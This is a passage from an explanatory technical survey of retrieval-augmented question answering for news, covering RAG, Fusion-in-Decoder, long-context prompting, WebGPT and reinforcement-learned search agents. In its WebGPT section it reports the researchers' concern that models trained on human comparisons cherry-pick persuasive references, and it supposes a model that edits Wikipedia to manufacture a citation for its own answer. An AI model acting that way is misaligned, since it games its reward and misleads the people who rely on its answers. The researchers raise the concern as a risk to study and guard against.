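Suppose the question is which prime minister promised to raise British defence spending to 2.5% of GDP, and by what year. Passage 1 reports Starmer's promise for 2027 and has a weight of 0.6. Passage 2 reports Sunak's promise for 2030 and has a weight of 0.4. From either passage, the reader gives a probability of 0.9 to the name in that passage and 0.9 to its year, and 0.1 to the alternatives. For simplicity, each name and year is one token, and the year's probability doesn't depend on the name already written. The probability of "Starmer, 2027" is then

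RAG-Sequence: 0.6 × (0.9 × 0.9) + 0.4 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.49

RAG-Token: (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34

| Answer | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|
| Starmer, 2027 | 49% | 34% |
| Sunak, 2030 | 33% | 18% |
| Starmer, 2030 | 9% | 24% |
| Sunak, 2027 | 9% | 24% |

Both methods rank the correct answer first, but RAG-Token gives almost half of the probability to mixtures that neither article supports. Mixing is useful when an answer needs both passages. When RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it took *The Sun Also Rises* from one passage and *A Farewell to Arms* from another. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with short answers, the two methods scored almost the same, with 44.5% exact match for RAG-Sequence and 44.1% for RAG-Token.

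Lewis and colleagues trained the reader and DPR's question encoder together to raise the probability of the correct answers. If the reader gives the correct answer a higher probability from one passage than from the others, giving that passage more weight raises the answer's overall probability. The retriever can therefore learn which passages help without labels identifying them. On the development questions, RAG-Sequence scored 44.0% with this training, 41.2% with the retriever frozen, and 31.8% with BM25 in place of DPR. BM25 did slightly better on a fact-checking task, which Lewis and colleagues attributed to the many names in its claims.

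### Replacing the index

In the experiment most relevant to news, Lewis and colleagues changed the collection but kept the model the same. They built one index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another from December 2018. They then asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" about 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between those dates.

| Index | Correct for 2016 | Correct for 2018 |
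|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

With only 82 questions, the difference between 70% and 68% is a single answer. The gap between matched and mismatched years is far too large to be chance, so the answers clearly changed with the index. The 12% may be higher than the 4% because pages from 2018 often mention the previous office-holder, while pages from 2016 rarely name the next one.

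*Atlas* (2022) describes a larger version of this test, with 806 questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020. One asked which football club Theo Walcott played for (Arsenal in 2017, Everton in 2020). After training on the 2017 answers, the 11-billion-parameter Atlas model got 57.7% of them right with a 2017 index. With a 2020 index and no further training, it got 53.1% of the 2020 answers right and still gave the 2017 answer to 10.2% of the questions. A closed-book model of about the same size got 12.1% of the 2017 answers and 2.9% of the 2020 answers right.

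A newer index can also lower a test score. On Natural Questions, whose queries date from around 2018, Atlas scored 64.0% with Wikipedia from December 2018 and 59.6% with Wikipedia from December 2021. Presumably, some of the newer pages contained answers that were correct in 2021 but didn't match the benchmark's stored answers.

Both experiments are good evidence that replacing the documents can update a system's answers without retraining. But they tested an easier task than searching the news, because editors had already updated most of the pages in each Wikipedia snapshot. A news archive keeps old reports alongside new ones, and replacing the index doesn't help the model choose between them.

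### Fusion-in-Decoder: separate encoding, joint answering

RAG's reader processes one retrieved passage at a time. It can average the predictions it makes from each passage, but it can't connect a name in one with a date in another. Joining all the passages into a single input would solve this, but attention would need much more computation. If every token attends to every other, an input of n tokens needs n² comparisons.

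Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, found a compromise that relies on the two halves of an encoder-decoder transformer. The encoder turns the input into vectors, one for each token, and the decoder writes the output while attending to those vectors. In their design, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), the encoder processes each passage separately, together with its title and the question. The system then joins all the vectors into one long sequence for the decoder:

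question + passage 1 → encoder → vectors H₁

question + passage 2 → encoder → vectors H₂

… and so on, up to question + passage 100 → encoder → vectors H₁₀₀

H₁, H₂, … H₁₀₀ → decoder → answer

The probability of the answer is

p(y | x) = Π_i p(y_i | y₁ … y_(i−1), H₁, H₂, … H_k)

The decoder can use any token from any passage as it generates each word. This formula has no sum over passages and no retriever weight.

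Izacard and Grave used 100 passages and truncated each input to 250 tokens. Encoding the passages separately, as FiD does, takes 100 × 250² = 6.25 million token comparisons per attention layer. Encoding them as one input of 25,000 tokens would take 25,000² = 625 million, 100 times as many. The encoder's attention computation grows linearly with the number of passages in FiD, but quadratically when the passages are joined.

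Attention is only part of the encoder's work, however. de Jong, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2022), in *FiDO*, estimate the multiplications in one encoder layer as

12 × n × d² + 2 × n × m × d

where n is the total number of tokens, m is the number of tokens that each one attends to, and d is the length of the vectors. The first term covers work done on each token by itself. In the larger FiD model d is 1,024, so separate encoding takes about 315 + 13 = 328 billion multiplications per layer, and joint encoding would take 315 + 1,280 = 1,595 billion. Separate encoding therefore makes the encoder about five times cheaper overall. That is a large saving, but a long way from a hundredfold.

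It also doesn't speed up the decoder, which is the slowest part of the system. De Jong and colleagues found that FiD's decoder took most of the time needed to answer a question, even though it performed about a sixth as many operations as the encoder. This is because the hardware has to fetch stored data for all the passages from memory for every token the decoder writes. They made FiD about seven times faster by giving the decoder fewer attention layers over the passages and reducing the data each of those layers has to fetch.

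FiD's accuracy on Natural Questions was much higher than RAG's:

| System | Weights in the reader | Retriever | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, closed-book | 11 billion | none | 36.6% |
| RAG-Sequence | 400 million | DPR | 44.5% |
| FiD | 770 million | BM25 | 44.1% |
| FiD | 220 million | DPR | 48.2% |
| FiD | 770 million | DPR | 51.4% |

T5, a Google model, is the best closed-book system in this comparison. FiD, which is built from smaller versions of T5, has about a fourteenth as many weights but scored 7.5 points higher when it used BM25. Izacard and Grave note that the two systems need about the same amount of memory once the Wikipedia text is included. The comparison therefore shows that text is a good place to store facts, not that FiD needs less storage.

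The FiD model with 220 million weights also beat RAG, so FiD's lead can't come from a larger reader. The number of passages may explain the lead as much as joint decoding does. Lewis and colleagues trained RAG with five or ten passages, while FiD used 100, and FiD's accuracy kept rising as passages were added. None of these questions were about recent news, but researchers later used FiD to forecast events from dated news articles.

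### Back to the prompt

RAG and FiD both need training on questions and answers before they can use passages well. This training requires the model's weights, which companies that sell access to their models usually keep private. FiD also needs an encoder, but most large language models have only a decoder, which processes the input and generates the answer with the same set of layers. *UNREAL* (2026) mentions the same mismatch as a limitation of a more recent encoder-decoder design.

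Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, without training it further. Their prompt contained 15 examples, each with a piece of evidence, a question and an answer. It ended with a paragraph found with Google Search and the new question. Gopher could take in only 2,048 tokens, and the average page was 2,056 words long, so the system supplied one six-sentence paragraph at a time. It generated four answers from each of 50 paragraphs and used Gopher's probabilities to choose among the 200 candidates. This scored 38.4% on Natural Questions, up from 25.8% closed-book. FiD had scored 51.4% with less than 1/300 as many weights.

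Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, simplified the method further by putting a retrieved passage at the front of the input. For text prediction, they replaced the passage every four tokens, using the latest 32 tokens as a BM25 query. On a collection of news articles, perplexity fell from 21.3 to 16.1 for the smallest GPT-2 model and from 12.4 to 10.1 for the largest. They also gave Meta's LLaMA-13B two passages with each question from Natural Questions. Its exact-match score rose from 12.0% to 31.0% with no training or worked examples. That is still well below FiD, perhaps partly because exact match penalises a model that hasn't learned to answer in the expected short form.

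Since then, context windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to hundreds of thousands, and developers now train general models to follow instructions about the text in a prompt. By November 2026, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, could describe putting the question and passages into the prompt as "the default", with FiD among the alternatives. The model takes in everything together:

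instructions + article 1 + article 2 + … + question → model → answer

p(y | x) = Π_i p(y_i | z₁, z₂, … z_k, x, y₁ … y_(i−1))

Singh and colleagues used this format in their 2026 experiments, placing the top five passages before the question. According to *Beyond Independent Passages* (2025), the format's main advantage is that the model can relate the passages to one another.

With this design, the computation for attention again grows with the square of the input length, but this matters less in a large model. In the formula from de Jong and colleagues, the work done on each token by itself grows with the square of d, the length of the model's vectors, while the attention term grows only in proportion to d. When d is 8,192, a common length in large models, processing 25,000 tokens together takes about 1.5 times as much computation as processing them as 100 separate passages. At FiD's size,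 the ratio was nearly five.

Computation is still a concern for longer prompts, and some researchers have gone back to encoding passages separately. *REFRAG* (2025) describes a system that compresses passages into vectors in advance and feeds these to a decoder-only model in place of most of the text. A small trained component selects which pieces to provide in full. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this works because there is almost no attention between tokens in different retrieved passages, and the method produces the first token of an answer up to 31 times sooner with no loss in perplexity. Perplexity is a weak test for news, though, because the few connections between passages may include the comparison of an old figure with a new one.

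RAG's formula gives every passage an explicit weight, so a developer can calculate how much each one contributed to a given word. In a long prompt, the retriever's scores affect only which articles appear and in what order, and it is hard to trace how the model uses each article. However, a developer can write the outlet and publication date above each article and ask the model to prefer the latest report. FiD would probably have needed retraining to use dates this way.

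## How much of each article, and how many articles, a model can use

A developer who puts news articles into a prompt has to fit them into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text that it can take in at once. The instructions, the question and the answer need room too, so

tokens per article × number of articles + tokens for everything else ≤ context window

A model's context window has a fixed size, so using more of each article leaves room for fewer articles. English text has roughly four tokens for every three words, so a 1,200-word report takes about 1,600 tokens. The table shows how many such reports fit in each model's window, whole or cut off after 512 tokens, with 500 tokens reserved for everything else. The window sizes, apart from Gopher's, come from *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

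| Model | Context window (tokens) | Whole reports | Reports cut at 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 2,048 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5, smaller window | 4,000 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4, larger early window | 32,000 | 19 | 61 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 400,000 | 249 | 780 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,050,000 | 655 | 2,049 |

Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) gets round the limit by encoding passages separately, so the limit applies to each passage and not to the total.

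### Cutting, splitting and summarising

The simplest way to shorten an article is to keep only the beginning. The Autocast forecasting experiments, described later, cut articles at 512 tokens. For the 1,200-word report, that keeps the first 384 words, or 32%.

Suppose the report covers Starmer's announcement on defence spending. The first 384 words almost certainly contain the 2.5% target and the 2027 deadline, because news reporters normally put the main facts first and the background last. The lost 816 words might explain how the government will pay for the increase, what the opposition thinks of it and what Sunak had promised a year earlier. Cutting therefore matters little for questions about the main event, but it can easily remove the answer to a question about the background. Cutting works less well on interviews and long features, which often reach their main point late. Many articles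 don't need cutting, since the median article in Common Crawl's news archive has about 330 words, or 440 tokens.

If the report is split into twelve 100-word passages, the retriever can choose the three that best match the question. These three take up about 400 tokens, fewer than the cut version, and can come from anywhere in the report. This method discards the text around each passage, which may be needed to work out who "he" is or which year "last year" was, and every passage that the retriever wrongly ranks low.

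A system can also trim the text within each passage. *EAR* (2026) kept only the text near the names of people, places and other entities, which cut three retrieved passages from 671 words to 420, and eight from 1,776 to 1,062. Across three models, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.6 percentage points to a gain of 5.9, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a loss of several points, so these results aren't good evidence that trimming is harmless. One of the models also did at least as well with no retrieved text, so its scores can't show whether trimming removed useful information.

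Another option is to have a language model summarise each article in light of the question, as the later forecasting system AutoCast++ does. Ten reports of 1,600 tokens each might become ten summaries of 100 tokens each, cutting the evidence in the final prompt from 16,000 tokens to 1,000. A model still has to process all 16,000 tokens, though one article at a time. The model that writes the answer can't recover anything the summaries leave out, which is a particular risk when reports disagree. A summary based on one article alone may omit a small qualification that would explain why another article gives a different figure.

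With a large context window, the system can skip all of this and supply whole articles, so no text is lost. But the reader model then has to process every token and find the relevant sentences itself.

### How many passages help

Izacard and Grave found that giving FiD 100 passages instead of 10 raised exact match by 3.5 points on Natural Questions and by 6 points on TriviaQA, a set of questions written by trivia enthusiasts. Most earlier systems had extractive readers, which select a span of text from one passage as the answer, and their accuracy peaked at around 10 to 20 passages. Izacard and Grave take the difference as evidence that models that write their answers are better at combining information from several passages.

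A simple calculation shows why accuracy can rise, flatten or peak as a model is given more passages. Suppose that going from 10 passages to 20 raises the share of questions with the answer in the input from 85% to 88%. If the reader is right 80% of the time with the answer in its input and 20% of the time without it, the extra 3% add 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 points. But if the extra text also lowers accuracy by 2 points on the 85% that already had the answer, it lowers overall accuracy by 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points, which nearly cancels the gain. Accuracy therefore keeps rising if the reader ignores irrelevant passages, but soon starts to fall if they easily distract it.

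FiD learned during training to ignore irrelevant passages. A version trained with five passages per question and tested with 100 scored only 37.8% on the Natural Questions development set, compared with 46.5% for a version trained with 100. The likely explanation is that the top five search results contain a larger share of relevant passages than the top 100, so a model trained on five gets little practice at ignoring irrelevant ones. Experiments in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada, 2024) support this. They trained FiD models on sets of ten passages and varied how many were relevant. When only one test passage was relevant, models trained with one relevant passage scored 69.8%, and models trained with three scored 53.9%. When three test passages were relevant, the models trained with three did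 better, scoring 93.0% against 88.6%.

Recent systems use general models without this special training, and they gain most from the first few results. In *ParallelSearch* (2025), going from one passage to ten raised exact match by about 6% and 7% on two sets of questions that need several facts. The biggest improvement came between one and three passages, and gains were small after five. The models in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) forecast events using retrieved news articles. Their accuracy levelled off at about five article extracts, both for a model with 8 billion weights and for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

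Harder searches justify more results. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) describes a search agent whose score on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, rose from 43.8% to 47.0% when each query returned eight results instead of four. Returning 20 results raised the score slightly further. *AuthTrace* (2026) found that answers kept improving as the number of passages increased from 5 to 15, even though a smaller share of the passages supported the answer. The best number therefore depends on how often the retriever fails to rank the answer near the top of its list, and it may differ between "What did Starmer announce?" and a question about an obscure detail that one local newspaper reported.

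### Why extra text can reduce accuracy

An irrelevant passage may contain a plausible wrong answer, such as a figure from an older report. Even a passage without one competes for attention. Attention turns the tokens' relevance scores, s, into shares that add up to 1:

share of token t = exp(s_t) / Σ exp(s of every token)

Suppose one relevant token has a score of 8 and every other token has a score of 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981, the relevant token gets 2,981 / (2,981 + 1,000) = 75% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens. Among 100,000 other tokens, it gets 3% with the same score.

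Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, observed this effect, called attention dilution, in a model with 0.6 billion weights. They gave the model a whole collection of documents as input and trained it to output the code number of the one that answered a question. With about 45,000 tokens of documents, it chose correctly for 95.8% of a set of web-search questions, about the same as a dense retriever built from the same base model (95.5%). With 10,000 documents, about a million tokens, it chose correctly 0.2% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the dense retriever. In one of the model's layers, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew.

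Part of the remedy was to multiply the scores by the logarithm of the collection's size. In the example above, a multiplier of 1 at 1,000 tokens becomes 1.67 at 100,000, which raises the relevant token's score to 13.3 and its share to 86%. This scaling, combined with a method that lets some layers attend to only a few documents, brought the model back to 20.0%. The model had trained on collections of only 256 documents, so a commercial model trained on long inputs may not collapse in the same way.

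The position of the evidence also affects how well a model answers. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues moved the passage containing the answer to different places in the prompt. The models of the time usually did best when it was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. FiD doesn't have this problem because, as Akimoto and colleagues point out, it encodes each passage without regard to its place in the list. Going back to a single long prompt reintroduces position effects, but a developer can reduce them by keeping the top-ranked article out of the middle.

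Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove both problems. They put all the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler text in between. They separately checked whether the model could repeat the evidence word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions, yet its accuracy on these questions was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank spaces, and even when they blocked all attention to it.

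The losses were much smaller in some larger models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics problems but only 1.0 on the exam questions. Google's Gemini lost 3.9 points on the exam questions but gained 6.2 on the mathematics. Looking up a figure in a news article probably resembles the exam questions more than the mathematics. Du and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, in which the model copies out the relevant evidence and then answers from a new, short prompt containing only that evidence. This improved GPT-4o's results on a long-input test by up to 4%.

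### Whether current models still lose accuracy

These experiments used either very small models or models from 2024 and earlier. Newer and larger models can handle far longer inputs, but most still lose accuracy as the input grows, and how much they lose depends on the task.

In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) grouped tasks by how the work grows with the number of documents. A model can find out when a company was founded by checking each document once, which takes 100 checks for 100 documents. To find every contradiction, it may have to compare every pair of documents, and N documents have N × (N − 1) / 2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 documents. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights separately on each of 22 tasks. As the input grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.910 to 0.788 on tasks that needed one check per document, and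 from 0.851 to 0.511 on tasks that required comparisons.

They also tested a version in which each document's tokens attend only to that document until the model reaches the question, much as in FiD. This made almost no difference to scores on the simple lookups, but it reduced scores on the comparison tasks by 27% even at 2,000 tokens, and the loss generally grew with length. Either design should therefore work for a lookup such as what Starmer announced. When the question is which of 50 reports disagree about the cost, the model has to compare them, and the full attention of a single prompt is worth the extra computation.

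Long inputs also make models more likely to invent answers. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database of fictional facts and asked questions, including some about people and things the documents didn't mention. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best of 35 open-weight models invented answers to 1.19% of these unanswerable questions. The lowest rate was nearly three times as high at 128,000 tokens, and all 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens exceeded 10%. Overall accuracy also fell. For example, GLM 4.5, a Chinese model, scored about 97% at 32,000 tokens and 87% at 128,000. Roig works for a company that sells AI systems to businesses, but a program scored the answers against the database, which leaves little room for bias in the scoring. For news, the result matters most when the archive contains no report of the event,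 because adding more articles to the prompt then makes a false answer more likely.

The strongest models of mid-2026 did better, but not perfectly. Anthropic published scores on GraphWalks, a test that fills the input with links between random codes and asks for all the codes a certain number of steps from a starting point. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, while GPT-5.5 scored 73.7 and 45.4. On an easier version, which asks only for the codes that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 99.96 and 97.5 at the same two lengths. Few questions about the news require following chains of links through a million tokens, so the easier version is probably the better guide to how well models handle such questions.

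In *SagaScale* (2026), a test on whole novels, most models with million-token windows became less accurate as the books got longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed steady. Accuracy can also fall at much shorter lengths. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models usually checked facts less accurately with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of text than with 2,000, even though the right evidence was always present.

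### Selected passages or the whole collection

Supplying a whole collection of articles can still work better than retrieving a few, because failed searches can reduce accuracy more than the extra text does.

Hamilton and colleagues made this comparison with the manuals for three factory machines, which together are short enough to fit into one prompt. They put 162 questions to GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. These are the averages for the two models:

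| Method | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three manuals | 73.1% | 247,754 | $0.118 |
| Passages chosen by meaning | 65.4% | 8,399 | $0.0045 |
| Passages chosen by keyword | 60.8% | 8,569 | $0.0046 |

Supplying the full manuals gave a score 7.7 points higher than the better retrieval method, at 26 times the cost. Answers took an average of 4.7 seconds with the full manuals and 5.4 with retrieval, a difference that could be due to chance. Out of 324 pairs of answers, only the full manuals led to a correct answer in 52, and only the retrieved passages did in 27, where a short prompt evidently helped more than complete information.

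Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, tested newer models and added an oracle condition, in which the model received only the pages with the evidence. Their 1,452 test questions were about charts, tables and text in PDF documents such as business reports and manuals. Partly correct answers counted half. These are the scores for five of their nine models:

| Model | Right pages only | Top three retrieved pages | All pages |
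|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.1% | 37.1% | 28.2% |

All nine models did worse with the whole document than with only the right pages. The newest models lost so little accuracy that they did better with the whole document than with three retrieved pages, while the older and smaller ones mostly did better with retrieval. So which method is more accurate has changed with the models, at least for single documents.

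However, in the "all pages" condition, the system read documents of more than eight pages in batches and then combined what it had found, which is closer to summarising each part for the question than to using a single prompt. The results therefore support processing every page more than putting every page into one input. A retriever may also find the right paragraph in a news article, which is mostly plain text, more easily than the right table in a financial report.

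### What larger windows have changed

In 2022, Lazaridou and colleagues had to give Gopher one paragraph at a time because its context window was small. A developer today can supply dozens of complete articles without specially training the model that reads them, and has little reason to cut a 1,200-word report at 512 tokens.

The whole archive is still far too big for a prompt. At the median length of 440 tokens, Common Crawl's 1.36 billion news articles would total about 600 billion tokens, or 600,000 prompts of a million tokens each. A retriever therefore has to do nearly all of the selecting, however well the language model handles long inputs.

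A single day's news, however, can fit into GPT-5.4 mini's window. At the same median length, the 470 articles behind *OKBench*'s main set of questions would total about 207,000 tokens. At the model's price of $0.75 per million input tokens, including all of them would cost about 16 cents per question, compared with a tenth of a cent for the top three articles. For all 2,350 questions, the total would be about $364 instead of $2.30, before any discount for reusing the same text. On that test, BM25 with three articles already brought a much weaker model to within 1.3 points of its oracle score, so including every article could improve accuracy very little.

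## Letting the model run its own searches: WebGPT and search agents

Most of the question-answering systems described so far search once, before the reader model writes anything. This works when the question contains the words needed to find the answer, but it often fails when those words appear only in an article the system has not found yet.

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, give an example of such a question: how many payloads in total did the two lunar landers that SpaceX launched on 15 January 2025 carry? A search for these words returns reports of the launch, which name the landers as Blue Ghost and Resilience but may not list their cargo. The articles that do list it are often about only one lander. BM25 would rank them low, because the question doesn't contain the rare words "Blue Ghost" or "Resilience". A person would read a launch report and then search again:

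"two lunar landers SpaceX 15 January 2025" → Blue Ghost and Resilience

"Blue Ghost payloads" → 10

"Resilience lander payloads" → 6

Some questions take several searches because later queries depend on what the first one found. Taking more results from the first search is of limited help. In 2022, Lazaridou and colleagues sent questions unchanged to Google and kept the 50 most relevant paragraphs. These contained the answer for 85.0% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset, but for only 55.5% of those in HotpotQA, which need facts from more than one page.

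### WebGPT's text browser

OpenAI built an early system that could search again. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained versions of GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion weights, to operate a web browser that shows pages as plain text. The model controls the browser by writing commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results |
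| Click | Opens a link |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next occurrence of some text |
| Scroll, Top, Back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| Quote | Saves an extract from the page as a reference |
| End | Stops browsing, either to write the answer or to reject the question |

At each step, the model receives a written summary with the question, the visible part of the current page and a list of its past actions. It writes one command, the software carries it out, and the model receives a new summary. The summary is its only memory of earlier steps, so the input stays short enough for GPT-3's small context window.

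Browsing ends when the model writes the End command or reaches the limit on actions (100 in the main tests) or on the total length of quotes. The model then receives only the question and the quotes, and writes an answer with numbered references. The software saves each quote with the page's title and web domain but not its publication date. This is a serious gap for news questions, because the model can't distinguish a new report from an old one unless the quote mentions a date.

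### Training on demonstrations and comparisons

GPT-3 could not use the browser at first because it had not been trained on the commands. Nakano and colleagues therefore paid people to answer questions with a graphical version of the same browser, and recorded about 6,200 demonstrations. Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to predict the person's next command from the summary of the screen, a method called behaviour cloning.

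A model that only imitates people is unlikely to do much better than they do. In the next stage, people therefore compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, most of them written by models, and chose the better one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which takes in a question and an answer with its references and outputs a score, r. Training fits the scores to the formula

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

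A lead of one point means that people should prefer A 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%.

In best-of-n selection, WebGPT answers the same question n times, with a separate browsing session for each attempt, and returns the answer that the reward model scores highest. With n = 64, people preferred the result to a single answer from the behaviour-cloned model 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to raise its reward scores. People preferred that version to the behaviour-cloned model 58% of the time, but adding it to best-of-64 brought little further benefit, so the final system used best-of-n alone. Best-of-64 may work well because its attempts visit many more websites, and the reward model can score them afterwards based on what each one found.

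The method required a lot of labor and computation. The demonstrations and comparisons took roughly 5,000 hours in total, at about 15 minutes per demonstration and 10 per comparison. Each answer from the best system also required 64 browsing sessions.

### How well WebGPT answered

On ELI5 questions, people preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful because the demonstrators wrote in a style similar to the model's and also gave references, which made accuracy easier to check.

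WebGPT was also tested on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The second figure is needed because "I have no comment" counts as true. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions, while WebGPT nearly always attempted an answer. These attempts sometimes led it to unreliable websites, and in one answer it wrote that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

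TriviaQA was the test most like looking up a fact in the news. GPT-3 scored 58.7% without browsing and 69.5% when it also received WebGPT's output. On questions that shared neither wording nor answers with the training set, the scores were 39.0% and 52.4%.

None of these tests measured whether WebGPT could find the latest information. Graders in the Reddit comparison had instructions to accept any answer that had been accurate at some point in the previous ten years, so they could accept Barack Obama, Donald Trump or Joe Biden as the current US president.

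### References that persuade

When people compared answers for training, they judged whether reliable references supported each claim, but they didn't have to research the question themselves. This made their ratings faster and more consistent. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure also gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick" references that graders will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. For example, if nine news reports give one casualty figure and a tenth gives another, an answer that quotes only the tenth looks well supported.

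WebGPT also showed early signs of accepting false assumptions in a question. The researchers wrote 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, with a sceptical, a neutral and a believing version for each topic. The believing versions led to inaccurate answers more often, though the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The researchers expected cherry-picking to get worse with more capable models. They suggest debate as one remedy, in which models look for evidence for and against a claim.

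Live web access also carries a risk. A model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reference for its own answer, and training could reinforce this behaviour if it earned a high score. WebGPT, however, could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links.

### Searching once and answering many times

Lazaridou and colleagues did not need to collect demonstrations or comparisons. Their system, described earlier, prompted Gopher with one paragraph retrieved through Google at a time and then had to choose among 200 candidate answers.

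The simplest rule was to choose the answer to which Gopher gave the highest probability. This scored 32.7% on Natural Questions. A better rule combined that probability with several others, including the probability of the question given the paragraph and the answer. This checks whether the two explain the question. A paragraph about a different election, for instance, might make "Macron" a likely answer but the question itself unlikely. The combined score raised accuracy to 38.4%, although a model with only 7 billion weights computed the extra probabilities. These are the results on all four sets of questions:

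| Question set | Closed-book | Google search, 200 candidates | Correct evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.8% | 38.4% | 61.7% |
| HotpotQA | 21.2% | 30.3% | 54.8% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 44.5% | 57.2% | 66.6% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no puzzles) | 61.0% | 66.2% | 80.4% |

Much of the gain came from having many candidates. With one answer from one paragraph, the model scored 23.1% on Natural Questions, compared with 21.7% for one closed-book answer. The method therefore needs little human labour but a lot of computation. It also works with smaller models. A 7-billion-weight model given five paragraphs from Google results beat closed-book Gopher, which is 40 times larger.

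One test used 80 questions about events in 2021 or later, after Gopher's training text ended. Search raised exact match from 15.8% to 22.4% under the simpler rule for choosing answers. The difference is about five questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The 22.4% was also lower than the 28.1% on the full set, where most questions were about earlier years. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that outdated knowledge in Gopher's weights conflicted with the newer text.

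Sampling 200 answers cannot solve the lunar lander problem, because the system still sends only one search query. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that models should learn to split a complex question into simpler searches.

### The loop that search agents use

A search agent is a language model that issues queries, opens pages and decides when to stop and answer. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) traces the current design to prompting methods such as ReAct and IRCoT, which alternate between reasoning and searching. The basic loop is short:

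```
history = instructions + today's date + question

repeat until the step limit:
    output = model(history)        # some reasoning, then one action
    add output to history

    if the action is SEARCH:  add titles, links and snippets to history
    if the action is OPEN:    add the text of the page to history
    if the action is ANSWER:  return the answer
    otherwise:                add an error message to history

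return "no answer found"
```

The model only produces text. Ordinary software recognises an action in that text, runs the search and adds the results to the history, so the model can use them in its next step. In the lunar lander example, the history after the first search contains the names "Blue Ghost" and "Resilience", which the model can copy into its next queries.

Larger context windows have made the browser simpler than WebGPT's. The agent can keep its full history instead of a short summary, and it can read a long page without scrolling. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), described below, gave each agent a 256,000-token context window and up to 250 steps. Other systems shorten pages before the agent receives them. In the prompt from *TSRL* (2026), for example, the agent must describe the information it needs when it opens a page, and the tool returns only the related content.

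### Training the loop with reinforcement learning

A prompt can describe the loop, but the model may still write poor queries or stop at the wrong time. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to search without any human demonstrations. They used versions of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 3 and 7 billion weights. The model attempts a question by running the loop, and a program compares its final answer with the stored one:

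reward = 1 if the answers match exactly, otherwise 0

Training raises the probability of the text in attempts that did better than expected and lowers it in those that did worse. Jin and colleagues tried two algorithms, GRPO and PPO. In GRPO, the expected reward is the average over several attempts at the same question. If two of five attempts are correct, the average is 0.4, so each correct attempt is 0.6 above it and each wrong one is 0.4 below. Their main results came from PPO, which uses a second model to estimate the expected reward. PPO learned more slowly than GRPO but was more stable.

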